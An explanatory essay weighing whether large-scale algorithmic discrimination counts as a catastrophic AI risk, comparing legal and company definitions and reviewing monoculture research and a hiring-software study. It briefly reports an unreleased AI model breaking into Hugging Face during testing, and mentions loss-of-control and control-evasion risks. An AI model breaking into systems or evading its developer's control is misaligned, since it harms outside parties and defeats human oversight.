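# Whether large-scale algorithmic discrimination counts as a catastrophic AI risk

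## What large-scale algorithmic discrimination is and why its status is disputed

Algorithmic discrimination occurs when an automated system causes people in a protected group, such as a race or sex, to be treated worse or to have worse outcomes than others. Employers use automated systems to screen job applicants, banks to assess borrowers, hospitals to decide which patients get extra care, and public authorities to select people for fraud checks. When many organisations rely on one system, or on products built on one model, the same unfairness can affect millions of people at about the same time.

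Governments and AI companies have begun to single out a few AI risks as catastrophic, meaning roughly that the possible harm is so large or lasting that it calls for exceptional precautions. Some scholars, legislators and campaigners want large-scale algorithmic discrimination included. Others regard it as a serious but more ordinary harm that rights and anti-discrimination law should handle. Part of the disagreement comes from differing definitions of "catastrophic".

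### How an automated system comes to discriminate

Most of these systems make a statistical guess. A developer collects records of past cases, chooses a quantity to predict (the target), and runs a learning algorithm that fits a mathematical function to the records. Given a new person's details, the function estimates the target, and the estimate informs a recommendation or decision. In *Three lessons for and from algorithmic discrimination*, the ethicist Thomsen gives the example of a bank that denies a loan because the function marks the applicant as likely to default. Nobody involved has to be prejudiced for this to happen. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025), a report for the Council of Europe's anti-discrimination department, has as its main warning that automated decisions can look rational and neutral and still be unlawful.

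Skewed training data can cause algorithmic discrimination. The data may include too few members of a group for the model to fit them well, which is a common explanation for why some facial recognition performs poorly on darker skin. The data may also include enough members of a group but reflect past prejudice. If supervisors have habitually rated women lower than they deserved, a model trained on those ratings will accurately predict low ratings for women. Testing the model on records held back from training will not reveal the bias, because those records are biased in the same way.

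Deleting race or sex from a model's inputs often fails to prevent discrimination, because other inputs correlate with them. A postcode can reveal a good deal about a person's race, and height or hobbies can reveal a good deal about their sex. Thomsen calls features "gender-proxied predictors" when they predict job performance only because they correlate with gender. With enough correlated inputs, a model can recover much of the deleted information.

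The choice of what to predict can do as much damage as the data. In the Time magazine article *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, Brauner and Chan (2023) describe a health system whose designers meant to allocate care by need but measured need by the cost of past care. Less money had historically been spent on Black patients, so the system rated a Black patient as healthier than an equally ill white patient and gave them lower priority. A system that predicted costs perfectly would still have discriminated.

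### Direct discrimination, disparate impact and the four-fifths rule

A hypothetical case shows how lawyers classify such outcomes. A firm receives 1,000 applications, 500 from men and 500 from women, and uses software to choose who gets an interview.

If the software takes each applicant's sex as an input and subtracts ten points from every woman's score, that is direct discrimination, because group membership itself causes the difference in treatment. Now suppose the software has no information about sex but awards points for an unbroken work record over the past five years, and more of the women have gaps because they have cared for children. It selects 200 men and 140 women. The rule is neutral but disadvantages a protected group. If the firm cannot adequately justify it, US law calls the result disparate impact and EU law calls it indirect discrimination.

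The software selected 40% of men and 28% of women, a ratio of 0.70. Under the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.80 calls for scrutiny. The software would have had to select 160 women, or 32%, to reach that threshold. Falling below it only prompts an inquiry, in which the firm might show that the job requires recent, continuous practice. Software that selected 165 women would meet the threshold, but women would still lose places. In a small firm with five applicants of each sex, chance alone could easily produce a ratio of one half.

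Thomsen argues that the employer's intention does not separate direct from indirect discrimination in hiring. He considers four versions of a hiring system, which vary in whether the employer means to exclude women and whether the system uses gender itself or only proxies for it. In his view, all four discriminate in some form. An employer could include gender among the inputs without realising what the effect would be. This matters when comparing discrimination with other AI risks, because plans against AI-assisted weapons or hacking usually assume there is an attacker to stop, while a discriminatory screening tool may have a vendor and a buyer, neither of whom wanted the result.

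### What scale adds

A prejudiced manager harms only their own applicants. In the invented case, the software selects 60 fewer women than men at one firm. If 500 firms license it and attract similar applicants, the gap grows to 30,000. A woman rejected by one firm also faces the same criterion at the next, so applying elsewhere, the usual response to an unfair employer, no longer helps. Scale also makes repair easier, because a vendor who fixes the model fixes it for all 500 firms, which no campaign against 500 prejudiced managers could do.

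Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, define discrimination at scale as systematic differential treatment based on protected characteristics, through AI systems and digital platforms. They mean a pattern that affects a substantial part of a protected group across the EU, not a single biased output. Their leading example is one widely used language model whose bias affects hiring, lending and the moderation of online posts at the same time.

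That example depends on a general-purpose AI model, a fairly new kind of product that can do many kinds of task and be built into many other products. Large language models, which produce text and computer code, are the best known. The most capable general-purpose models at a given time are called frontier models. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Few organisations can afford that, but many can build on the resulting models.

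However, large-scale harm does not require a frontier model. Brauner and Chan point to the Dutch tax administration, which used automated risk profiles and wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of fraud, pushing them into poverty by demanding repayment. Both this system and the health care algorithm were specialised, so rules that applied only to frontier models would have missed them.

### The short list of gravest risks

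Policy on frontier models nonetheless concentrates on a few dangers, usually chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models adds harmful manipulation. Bengio and colleagues report that twelve companies published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025. These documents describe how developers will manage risks as their models grow more capable. Whether a risk is listed affects what developers test for and what would lead them to hold a model back.

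The first edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert survey, covered bias and recorded growing evidence of it in general-purpose systems, including newly detected forms. Bengio and colleagues left bias out of the 2026 edition, along with privacy, copyright and environmental effects. They explain that they narrowed the survey to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, where uncertainty is greatest, and wanted to complement the work of bodies with a broader focus, such as a United Nations scientific panel. The omission therefore does not mean that they found bias to be minor. The 2026 edition also has sections on the labour market and human autonomy, neither of which involves weapons or machines escaping human control.

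The argument over priorities became prominent in 2023. In May of that year, more than 100 AI professors, along with AI executives and other scholars, signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. In June, Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, told the BBC that extinction was possible but the likelihood was "quite small". The Daily Friend's *EU official dismisses threat of AI* (2023) quotes her as saying, "I think the AI risks are more that people will be discriminated [against]". Global Government Forum's *AI could deny vulnerable citizens public services, fears EU chief* also reports her examples, which were a bank deciding on a mortgage and a town's social services. Vestager was comparing how likely the two dangers are, not how bad they would be. Someone who accepted her odds could still give extinction priority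 because so much more is at stake.

In August, Brauner and Chan, who had helped collect signatures for the May statement, replied to the general complaint that talk of extinction distracts from present harm. They argued that the two problems share root causes. Engineers do not know how to build AI systems that reliably behave as intended, and competition combined with weak accountability pushes organisations to deploy them anyway. The health care algorithm illustrates the first cause, and the Dutch authority, which automated in the name of efficiency, illustrates the second. Some remedies would then address both problems. Independent audits, for example, have already uncovered bias in facial recognition and might one day catch a system subverting human control.

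This is a good argument for cooperation. It does less to settle how the harms rank, since two harms can have the same cause and differ enormously in size. Some discrimination also has a different cause. If an employer sets out to exclude women and trains software to do it, the system is behaving as intended. Brauner and Chan acknowledge that work on present harms sometimes differs from work on extinction.

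### The two positions

Hacker and colleagues argue for including large-scale discrimination because it meets four criteria drawn from the study of systemic risk in finance and other fields: the scale of the damage, harm to groups or institutions beyond the sum of individual losses, possible irreversibility, and connections through which a failure can spread. They argue that it can affect much of a protected group, and that disadvantages in work, housing and credit compound one another until they alter social structures and politics. They add that neither an apology nor a model update undoes the effects of systematic exclusion, and that products built on a biased model inherit the bias. They call the risk "systemic" rather than "catastrophic", but in EU law the "systemic" label triggers the heaviest duties on developers of general-purpose models, so they are asking for much the same treatment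 in practice.

Peter Kyle, as the UK's technology secretary, took the other side in February 2025 when he renamed the government's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, he said that its staff were scientists studying "the most serious emerging risks", and he named chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and the undermining of human control. He said that losing control of advanced AI would be catastrophic. He also argued, on grounds unrelated to severity, that politicians rather than the institute's researchers should decide what counts as bias or discrimination. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, issued the same day, confirmed that the institute would not focus on bias.

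Kyle did not claim that existing law already deals with algorithmic discrimination, which is a separate argument that needs its own evidence. His point about political judgement is weaker than it first looks because, although people dispute what counts as unjustified disadvantage, measuring a gap between two selection rates is ordinary statistics. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, was "deeply concerned" by the change, according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*.

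### What would settle it

Whether large-scale algorithmic discrimination counts as catastrophic depends largely on how severe the harm can get. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of published AI risks, found unfair discrimination in 63% of the documents it reviewed, but that figure measures attention, not severity. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues had 272 experts judge 24 AI risks, including discrimination, over several rounds in which participants saw one another's reasoning. On average, the experts gave each of the 24 risks more than a 5% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030, even if governments and companies took cost-effective precautions. Discrimination was not among the five they judged most severe. The 5% figure deserves caution because experts asked to spread probability over five levels of harm may put a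 little on the top level whatever the risk.

The severity of the harm also depends on how widespread it is, meaning how many decision-makers use the same model and whether its bias runs against the same people each time. Reversibility is harder to judge. A vendor can correct a model in a day, and a court can order compensation, but neither gives back the years someone spent out of work. Hacker and colleagues' case depends heavily on the claim that the damage lasts, but they don't measure how long.

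The remaining question is who already deals with the problem. In the UK, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) describes the law that applies to AI as "patchy and confused", with many regulators and none in charge of coordination. The committee also warned that harms from AI may occur very quickly and on a huge scale, and asked for a dedicated AI bill and a new regulator to protect human rights. Someone could accept all of these findings, and see the gap in the law as a reason to strengthen it, without counting discrimination as a catastrophic risk.

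## What makes a risk catastrophic

Researchers, legislators and companies define catastrophic harm differently, and large-scale discrimination meets some of their definitions but not others. The definitions differ on how many people must suffer or how much money they must lose, which kinds of loss count, and whether the losses must come from one event.

### Global catastrophe

The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković gave a widely used academic definition in the introduction to their edited collection *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). In their deliberately loose wording, a global catastrophic risk is one that might do "serious damage to human well-being on a global scale". They considered an event that killed 10,000 people or did $10 billion of damage, such as a major earthquake, too small to count. One that killed 10 million people or cost $10 trillion, such as an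 influenza pandemic, would count even if part of the world escaped. They did not set an exact threshold between these two levels.

This definition includes human extinction as the extreme case but doesn't require it, so biased lending software isn't ruled out just because it will never wipe out humanity. "Well-being" is a broad term that clearly covers the harm from years without work or credit, and Bostrom and Ćirković don't require the damage to occur within a set time. The harder requirements for discrimination to meet are the amount of damage and its geographic reach. A biased system used only by one country's institutions would not qualify, however badly it treated people there. A biased model used on every continent might have the necessary reach, but it would still have to do damage on the scale of a pandemic.

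### Thresholds of death and damage

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, became law in late September 2025. Wharton's *SB 53*, a guide for developers, calls it the first US statute to focus squarely on AI safety. The act, as recorded in AGORA's database of AI laws (*California SB 53*, 2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's building, storing, using or releasing a frontier model will "materially contribute" to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must arise from "a single incident" in which the model did one of a few things listed in the act.

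According to the law firm Goodwin's summary, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the state's definition of catastrophic risk covers a model helping someone create or release a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control. Legislators excluded risks from publicly accessible information, lawful activity by the federal government, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute.

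Large-scale discrimination meets the opening words of this definition. It is foreseeable, since it has already happened, and it is clearly material. But it fits almost none of the remaining criteria well. The casualty threshold, at least, seems to have been negotiated rather than set at a natural boundary. In an earlier analysis of the bill for the California State Assembly, the threshold was more than 100 deaths, with the same $1 billion alternative.

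OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy for deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release, set a much higher bar in April 2025. It defines "severe harm" as "the death or grave injury of thousands of people" or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI says that it wants the worst risks to get attention in proportion to their magnitude, and that its other safety measures deal with many lesser harms.

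OpenAI may change this definition. In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company had begun to revise the framework. One of its unreleased models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during testing, and another, Astra, was close to the framework's critical threshold for hacking ability. OpenAI was still applying the framework on September 1, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra had met that threshold.

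OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, dated May 2026 and written to comply with SB 53 and the EU's rules, gives a second definition. It sets thresholds close to California's, at more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in property damage or losses, from a single incident. OpenAI acknowledges that the two documents may define catastrophic risk differently. Their financial thresholds differ by a factor of more than 100.

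For discrimination, the difference in the definitions' wording matters more than the difference in their numbers. OpenAI's definition of severe harm covers economic damage in general, not only damage to property, and does not require the harm to come from a single incident. It would therefore include wages that people never earned because hiring software rejected them.

The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that the risks OpenAI tracks must be plausible, measurable, novel, and either immediate or irreversible, as well as severe. Algorithmic discrimination is plausible and measurable. Its novelty is debatable, since lenders and employers discriminated long before they had computers, although a single model doing it across a whole economy is newer. It is rarely immediate in the way an explosion is, so whether it meets the last criterion would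 depend largely on whether anyone can undo the damage.

### Societal-scale harm

Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, a classification of large-scale AI risks, distinguish harm to individual people from harm to a whole society, but also count harms to individuals and groups as societal-scale "when sufficiently widespread". Discrimination can qualify under this definition without killing anyone and without any single incident. But Critch and Russell set no figure and don't explain how widespread is sufficient, so a sceptic and a campaigner could both accept the definition and still disagree about whether any given case meets it.

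"TASRA: A Taxonomy and Analysis of Societal-Scale Risks from AI" sorts risks by accountability, based on whose actions lead to the harm, whether those people act together, and whether they intend it. Discrimination appears in the first category, where nobody in particular is responsible. The paper illustrates it with a fictional algorithm that predicts whether a person will be arrested in the next year. Employers use it to screen applicants. Innocent people who share characteristics with past offenders struggle to find work, and more of them steal to meet basic needs. The police use the same algorithm to decide whom to investigate, and because unemployment predicts property crime, they arrest more unemployed people. News of the arrests feeds back into the algorithm, which then rates the same people as even more likely to be arrested.

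In this story, one part of humanity loses economic and legal power. Critch and Russell then describe how all of humanity could lose it, as automated companies trade mainly with one another until people can no longer shut them down. Competition between companies drives this second story, and it would happen the same way in a society without discrimination.

Critch and Russell also claim that racism and other injustices are risk factors affecting humanity's ability to survive as a healthy civilisation. A risk factor makes some other disaster more likely, so this claim does not show that discrimination is itself catastrophic. The remark about widespread harm better supports that conclusion.

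### Four criteria of systemic risk

Hacker and colleagues collected definitions of systemic risk from finance, nuclear safety and the study of complex systems, and based their four criteria on what the definitions had in common. The core idea came from finance, where local failures in the bank runs of the 1930s set off others until the whole banking system was in danger. Kaufman and Scott, whose definition is among the most cited, therefore described systemic risk as the risk of "breakdowns in an entire system", as opposed to failures of its parts.

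Of the four criteria, discrimination most easily meets scale. It could also plausibly cause collective harm, such as when an institution stops working or a group loses its voice in politics, though that is much harder to measure than a rejection rate. Irreversibility is harder to show, but Hacker and colleagues ask only that harm be "potentially" irreversible, which makes the criterion considerably easier to meet.

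Complexity fits algorithmic discrimination least well. In finance, it means that one institution's failure can bring down the next in ways nobody could fully predict. A lending market can exclude a minority for decades without breaking down, and the banks may prosper throughout. Hacker and colleagues point instead to stereotypes, which carry disadvantage from credit into housing and employment. This is a kind of spreading, but it is slow and can leave every institution involved financially sound.

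The criteria are also broad. Hacker and colleagues tested three contested harms against them and concluded that all three can be systemic risks: discrimination, the false statements that language models produce ("hallucinations"), and the environmental damage from AI's use of energy and water. The criteria do exclude isolated errors, even grave ones. For example, ChatGPT falsely linked a Norwegian man to child murder, but they don't consider such a case systemic if it remains exceptional. Meeting such broad criteria can show that discrimination belongs in the discussion, but not how it ranks against other risks.

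### Which losses count, and over what period

Suppose the police jail a man for a month because facial recognition software matched his face to the wrong photograph. His month in jail does not count under SB 53, since he is alive and uninjured and still owns what he owned before. Under OpenAI's definition of severe harm, his lost wages count, but his loss of liberty and the suspicion of his neighbours and his next employer do not. The same would be true if a thousand men were jailed this way, because the definitions exclude these types of loss regardless of the amount.

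Lost jobs fit some of these definitions better than others. The wages a rejected applicant would have earned are economic damage, so they count under OpenAI's definition, but it would be a stretch to call them damaged or lost property. Bostrom and Ćirković's "well-being" could also include liberty and social standing, although both of their fixed points are in deaths or dollars. Only two sources clearly cover all of these losses. Critch and Russell write about people becoming economically and legally disempowered, and Hacker and colleagues include the effects of systematic exclusion and disparagement.

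A practical argument for the narrower lists is that investigators can count deaths and price a wrecked power station, whereas two honest experts might disagree enormously about what a lost reputation is worth. But using economic damage as the common measure can understate harm to poorer people. If a biased model keeps two groups out of work for a year, and one earned half as much as the other, the poorer group loses half as much money, so its exclusion looks like the smaller harm. The health care algorithm that measured patients' needs by past spending had the same flaw.

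The single-incident rule also makes sense. Without it, a fault that wasted a dollar's worth of time for each of a billion users would count as a billion-dollar catastrophe, and almost any popular product would eventually qualify. An incident also has a date, which is useful in a law that sets a reporting deadline, such as the 15 days developers had in the version of SB 53 that the California State Assembly analysed.

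But the rule excludes nearly all discrimination, which happens one decision at a time, and would exclude other grave harms too. Critch and Russell give the example of lead in food. The amount in any one meal may be imperceptible, yet over time it can damage a population's mental health and the institutions that depend on it. Regulators test food even though no single meal counts as an incident, and Critch and Russell take that as a precedent for testing algorithms. A slow harm can therefore justify strict precautions. It is less clear that it should share a legal category with a chemical attack, because the precautions would be quite different.

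### Two million refused loans

A hypothetical case illustrates these differences. Several banks in one country use the same frontier model to assess loan applications. Over five years, it turns down two million people who would have repaid, all from an ethnic minority of ten million adults. Nobody dies, but each of them loses $3,000 on average because they paid more for credit elsewhere or opened a business late. The losses total $6 billion, spread over roughly 1,100 refusals a day.

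| Definition | Loss per person at which the case would qualify | Result at $3,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Global catastrophe | $5 million, to reach $10 trillion | Fails |
| Catastrophic risk under SB 53 | No amount is enough | Fails |
| OpenAI's severe harm | $100,000, if "hundreds of billions" starts at $200 billion | Fails |
| Societal-scale harm | No figure | Probably passes |
| Four criteria of systemic risk | No figure | Passes on scale; the rest depends on what follows |

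The $6 billion loss is six times the monetary threshold in SB 53, but the case falls outside the statute because the model has only assessed loans. It has not helped anyone build a weapon, carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime, or evaded its developer's control. Lawyers could argue over whether five years of refusals make up one incident, and over whether extra interest is lost property. But the case would stay outside the statute even if a faulty update caused all two million refusals in one night and a court accepted that the money was property. The same is true if the loss rises to $300,000 a person, or $600 billion in all. It would also be true if one in 20,000 of the rejected applicants died as a result, although those 100 deaths would be twice the number in the statute.

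The loan case involves a kind of loss that counts under OpenAI's definition of severe harm, but not enough of it. A sufficiently bad version would qualify. Anyone who wants SB 53 to cover the case must persuade legislators to add a new category of conduct, however large the harm is shown to be. To meet OpenAI's definition, they would need evidence that the harm is large enough, and the risk would still have to pass the company's other tests for tracking.

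When a definition gives no figure, whether a harm counts as catastrophic depends largely on which population it is compared with. In this case, two million people are a fifth of the minority but less than 1% of the country's population, if the country has 300 million inhabitants. Hacker and colleagues compare the number with the protected group, which makes the harm look large, while Critch and Russell don't specify which population to use.

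The numbers also aren't enough to decide whether the harm meets three of Hacker and colleagues' four criteria. If the rejected applicants all borrowed elsewhere at a higher rate, and the banks later refunded the difference with interest, the harm would be a very large collection of separate and mostly reversible losses. The harm could meet all four criteria if the refusals instead left whole neighbourhoods without new shops and jobs, while landlords and employers took thin credit records as a bad sign. Both cases begin with the same refusals, so researchers couldn't tell them apart by counting biased decisions and would have to follow the applicants for years.

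Some philosophers deny that it makes sense to add up modest losses to different people and compare the sum with a disaster, which is how all of these totals are used.

### Biased lending and black swans

In *Algorithmic Black Swans*, the legal scholar Kolt (2024) gives a reason to treat biased lending and AI catastrophes as different problems, even when both are large. The paper opens with biased lending algorithms as an example of the risks AI already poses, and argues that policymakers must also prepare for broader, longer-term ones. "Black swan" is Nassim Taleb's term for an event that lies outside normal expectations, has an extreme impact, and seems explainable only in hindsight. Kolt's examples from other fields include the 2008 financial crisis and the COVID-19 pandemic.

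Banks and regulators know that lending models can be biased, so the loan case is not a black swan. They could detect the bias by checking whether approved borrowers from the minority repay more reliably than other approved borrowers, a sign that the model has applied stricter criteria to them. Regulators can estimate how often this sort of harm happens and how much damage it does, set a standard, and test products against it. There are no past cases on which to base such estimates for an event that has never occurred. For those events, Kolt recommends that cost-benefit analysis give more weight to the worst outcomes, and that governments use a variety of regulatory strategies, so that a flaw in one is unlikely to undermine the others.

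Kolt also worried that unlikely disasters would be neglected, because people tend to overlook them and conventional risk analysis encourages officials to dismiss whatever they can't quantify. In 2024 Kolt judged that well-documented harms, such as racial bias in tools that predict reoffending, were receiving far more resources than threats to critical infrastructure or democratic institutions. Kolt also judged that proposals such as the EU AI Act mainly addressed immediate risks. SB 53, which came a year later, has the opposite emphasis.

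The division is not clean, even in Kolt's own article. Among the growing large-scale risks, Kolt includes automated systems in safety-critical settings that could "drastically amplify harmful biases" and entrench existing inequities. Kolt also warns that biased text generators could worsen political polarisation. On this account, bias is a familiar problem that might also contribute to a new kind of disaster.

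Predictability also does not separate discrimination from the dangers that are usually listed first. Developers have named AI-assisted biological weapons and cyberattacks in advance, and they test their models for the relevant abilities. Even the pandemic is a disputed example of a black swan, and Kolt concedes in a footnote that Taleb himself objected to calling it one. Kolt's distinction is a poor guide to which harms are worse, though it does help in choosing a method, because a regulator can audit a lending model against past loans but cannot audit a catastrophe that has no precedent.

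One part of Kolt's argument applies to both. Kolt explains the lack of investment in safety partly through the example of AI tools that write insecure code. The people who later use the software bear most of the losses. They struggle to trace those losses to the tool's developer, and each may lose too little to organise a claim. The total damage may sometimes exceed what one company could pay. The rejected borrowers are in much the same position. Few would sue over $3,000, many would never learn that a model had made the difference, and a small firm that built the lending product could not pay $6 billion. Developers' weak incentive to prevent such harm is a reason to require precautions before it occurs, whether or not anyone calls it catastrophic.

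## How one algorithm can shut the same people out everywhere

The 500 hypothetical firms that licensed the same hiring software are an example of algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms. The term comes from farming, where a single disease can ruin the harvest if every field contains the same crop. Later research builds on the definition in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021).

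Critics of monoculture fear that a shared algorithm concentrates errors on the same people, when those errors would otherwise be spread across many. If they are right, a shared algorithm both repeats an unfair decision and removes the victims' alternatives, which would strengthen the case for treating large-scale discrimination as catastrophic. Most of the evidence comes from hiring, including a 2026 study of about four million real job applications.

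### Scattered and concentrated rejections

If every employer rejects a share r of its applicants and decides independently of the others, the chance that n employers all reject the same person is r to the power n. When r is 40%, that chance is about 1% for five employers and about 0.01% for ten. If the employers instead share an algorithm that always gives the same verdict on the same person, anyone rejected by one employer is rejected by all of them. The chance of being rejected everywhere then stays at 40%, however many applications the person sends.

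If 1,000 people each apply to five employers, the employers issue about 2,000 rejections in total whether they decide independently or share an algorithm. With independent decisions, only about ten people get five rejections. If the employers share the algorithm, all five reject the same 400 people and none of the other 600.

Those 400 people face systemic rejection, meaning that every decision-maker they apply to turns them down. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) calls the wider pattern outcome homogenization and measures it by dividing the observed rate at which people fail everywhere by the rate expected if decisions were independent. A result of 1 means no more overlap than chance. In the example with five employers, the result is about 39.

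Employers rarely all use the same system. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues therefore asked whether systems that only share components also fail the same people. Using German credit records and US census data, they trained sets of models for tasks such as predicting whether someone has a job or health insurance. The models in a set learned either from the same sample of people or from separate samples of the same population. Sharing a sample generally made the models err on the same people more often but hardly changed their error rates, so ordinary accuracy tests would have missed the difference.

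In the census data, the overlap was clear for individuals but close to chance for racial groups. This difference matters because algorithmic discrimination concerns protected groups, and a system can keep failing the same people even if they don't share a race or sex.

The experiments also tested whether products built on one model inherit its faults, with mixed results. Among models that looked for earrings and necklaces in photographs of celebrities, those the researchers trained from scratch failed on the same faces more often than those they adapted from CLIP, a large image model. They had predicted the opposite. The results for text models fitted the prediction better, but depended considerably on how the researchers adapted the models. All these models were far less capable than those of 2026, so the experiments are weak evidence about current products, though they do show that models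 built on the same base don't necessarily make the same errors.

Different systems can also fail the same people for reasons unrelated to their design. In *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023), Toups, Bommasani and colleagues found overlapping failures across several kinds of deployed system, and improving the models mostly did not reduce the overlap. In dermatology, misdiagnoses by either of two dermatologists partly predicted which cases the models would get wrong, so some of the overlap probably comes from hard cases.

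### Why rejection everywhere might be a separate wrong

In 2022 the philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman argued that an arbitrary rule that wrongs no one when used by one employer can wrong people when used at scale. A manager who interviews only people with short surnames is hiring foolishly, but on their account doesn't wrong people with long surnames, because the manager doesn't owe it to them to pursue the firm's interests efficiently. If a popular algorithm picks up the same quirk from its training data, people with long surnames may lose access to most jobs in their field. Creel and Hellman hold that excluding people from such an important part of life needs a justification, and that an arbitrary rule cannot provide one. Even a rule that does help employers might not justify exclusion on that scale.

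This argument covers more than discrimination. People with long surnames, for example, are not a protected group. An algorithm could pass every standard test of fairness between groups and still repeatedly misjudge the same individuals. Creel and Hellman therefore suggest that employers choose at random among several equally accurate models for each decision, so that no single model's mistakes affect an applicant everywhere.

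Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2023) reach a similar conclusion in *Algorithmic Pluralism*, using the legal scholar Joseph Fishkin's theory of bottlenecks, the narrow points people must pass through to reach an opportunity. They retell a thought experiment about a society in which warriors have all the wealth and respect, and a single contest at age sixteen decides who becomes one. Even if every child had the same training and the judges were fair, a gifted craftsman could complain that his society offered only one way to succeed. Fishkin calls a bottleneck severe if it affects many people and opportunities and is hard to get around. A hiring algorithm that every employer used would be a severe bottleneck even if it were accurate.

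Employers might also have a selfish reason to avoid monoculture. In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, two firms each hire one person in turn from the same pool. Each firm can have its own staff rank the candidates, with some error, or use an algorithm that makes fewer errors but gives both firms the same ranking. They prove that, under certain conditions, there is always an algorithm that is more accurate than the staff and that both firms would rationally adopt, even though they would hire better people on average if neither used it. When both use the algorithm, the firm that hires second gets the algorithm's second choice, whereas its own staff would have ranked the candidates independently.

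The loss of welfare is probably limited. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a tight bound on how much welfare a hiring market can lose when firms share advice, and concludes that monoculture in such markets does not seem to pose "a grave risk to the overall welfare". However, welfare in Kleinberg and Raghavan's model means the total value of the people hired to the firms that hire them, so it leaves out applicants whom nobody hires. Kleinberg and Raghavan treat the danger of locking particular people out of a market as a separate concern, which their theorem doesn't address.

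### A study of one vendor's software

Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, were the first to observe one vendor's real decisions about the same applicants across many employers. The vendor, pymetrics, gave them records of 4,197,168 applications from 3,372,132 people between December 2018 and December 2022. The applications were for 1,746 positions at 156 employers in industries including finance, manufacturing and warehousing. The researchers' agreement with pymetrics let the company remove confidential information from the paper but not veto its findings.

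Applicants to these positions played 12 or 16 online games, which pymetrics used to measure traits such as processing speed, altruism and willingness to take risks. For each role, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish how at least 50 of the client's current employees played from how random people in its database did. The model scored each applicant from 0 to 1 and recommended those who scored above 0.5. On average, 41.8% of applications scored too low to be recommended. The researchers treat these as rejections, because the average position attracted 2,404 applications and recruiters could not have read them all.

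The games did not overtly involve race, and pymetrics tried to remove bias from every model it built. It seems to have succeeded if all the applications are pooled. The models recommended 52.5% of applications from Black people and 58.3% of those from white people, a ratio of 0.90, which is well above the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.80.

The results changed when the researchers examined each position separately, as US guidelines on employment discrimination require. They counted a position as having adverse impact on a group if it failed the four-fifths rule and the gap was statistically significant. Of the 772 positions with enough data on Black applicants, 82 (10.6%) had adverse impact on them. For Asian applicants the figure was 47 of 883 (5.3%), and for white applicants it was four positions. These counts include a correction for false alarms from testing hundreds of positions.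 Without the correction, 136 positions had adverse impact on Black applicants.

Pooling results across jobs can hide such gaps because a high rate in one job offsets a low rate in another. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues give the example of software that recommends only men as doctors and only women as nurses. Its overall recommendation rates for men and women could be identical.

The positions with adverse impact on Black applicants received nearly 40,000 applications from Black people, or 25.9% of all applications from that group. This counts every application to those positions, whether or not it was recommended. If those positions had recommended Black applicants at the same rate as the most successful group, another 11,513 applications would have gone forward, about 7% of all those from Black people. For Asian applicants, the shortfall was 29,320. The two shortfalls total roughly 41,000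 missed recommendations in four years at one vendor, though a recommendation only put an application in front of a recruiter.

These figures probably understate the problem because only 40% of applicants reported their race. The researchers did not guess the race of the others, so they missed some affected people and had to leave out positions where fewer than 30 applicants had reported it. However, some employers might have been able to justify the gaps, and the researchers could not tell whether pymetrics could have built a less discriminatory model that served the same purpose.

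The study also doesn't show that shared software discriminates more than employers would without it. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which the economists Kline, Rose and Walters sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies, some of which used algorithms. The experiment found discrimination against applicants with distinctively Black names in about 7% of positions. The two percentages are similar, but they come from different tests, so they can't show which rate is higher.

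### People whom no model recommended

About 84% of the people in the pymetrics data applied for only one position, so the researchers could study repeated rejection only among the rest. Of the 35,712 people who applied for exactly four positions, 10% received no recommendations. Of the 522 who applied for exactly ten, 4% (about 21 people) received none. The 4% figure appears in the paper's abstract, but it is far less reliable than the 10% figure because it comes from a much smaller group.

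The table compares these results with the two extremes, using the average rejection rate of 41.8%.

| | Four positions | Ten positions |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected by all if decisions were independent | 3% | 0.02% |
| Rejected by all in the pymetrics data | 10% | 4% |
| Rejected by all if one model made every decision | 41.8% | 41.8% |

The first row is only approximate, since rejection rates varied widely between positions. For a more careful baseline, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues used the actual rejection rates of the positions each person applied to, and calculated how often that person would be rejected from all of them if the decisions were independent. For every number of applications, people were rejected everywhere more often than this baseline, by far more than chance could explain. The models' decisions were therefore correlated, but still a long way from a complete monoculture.

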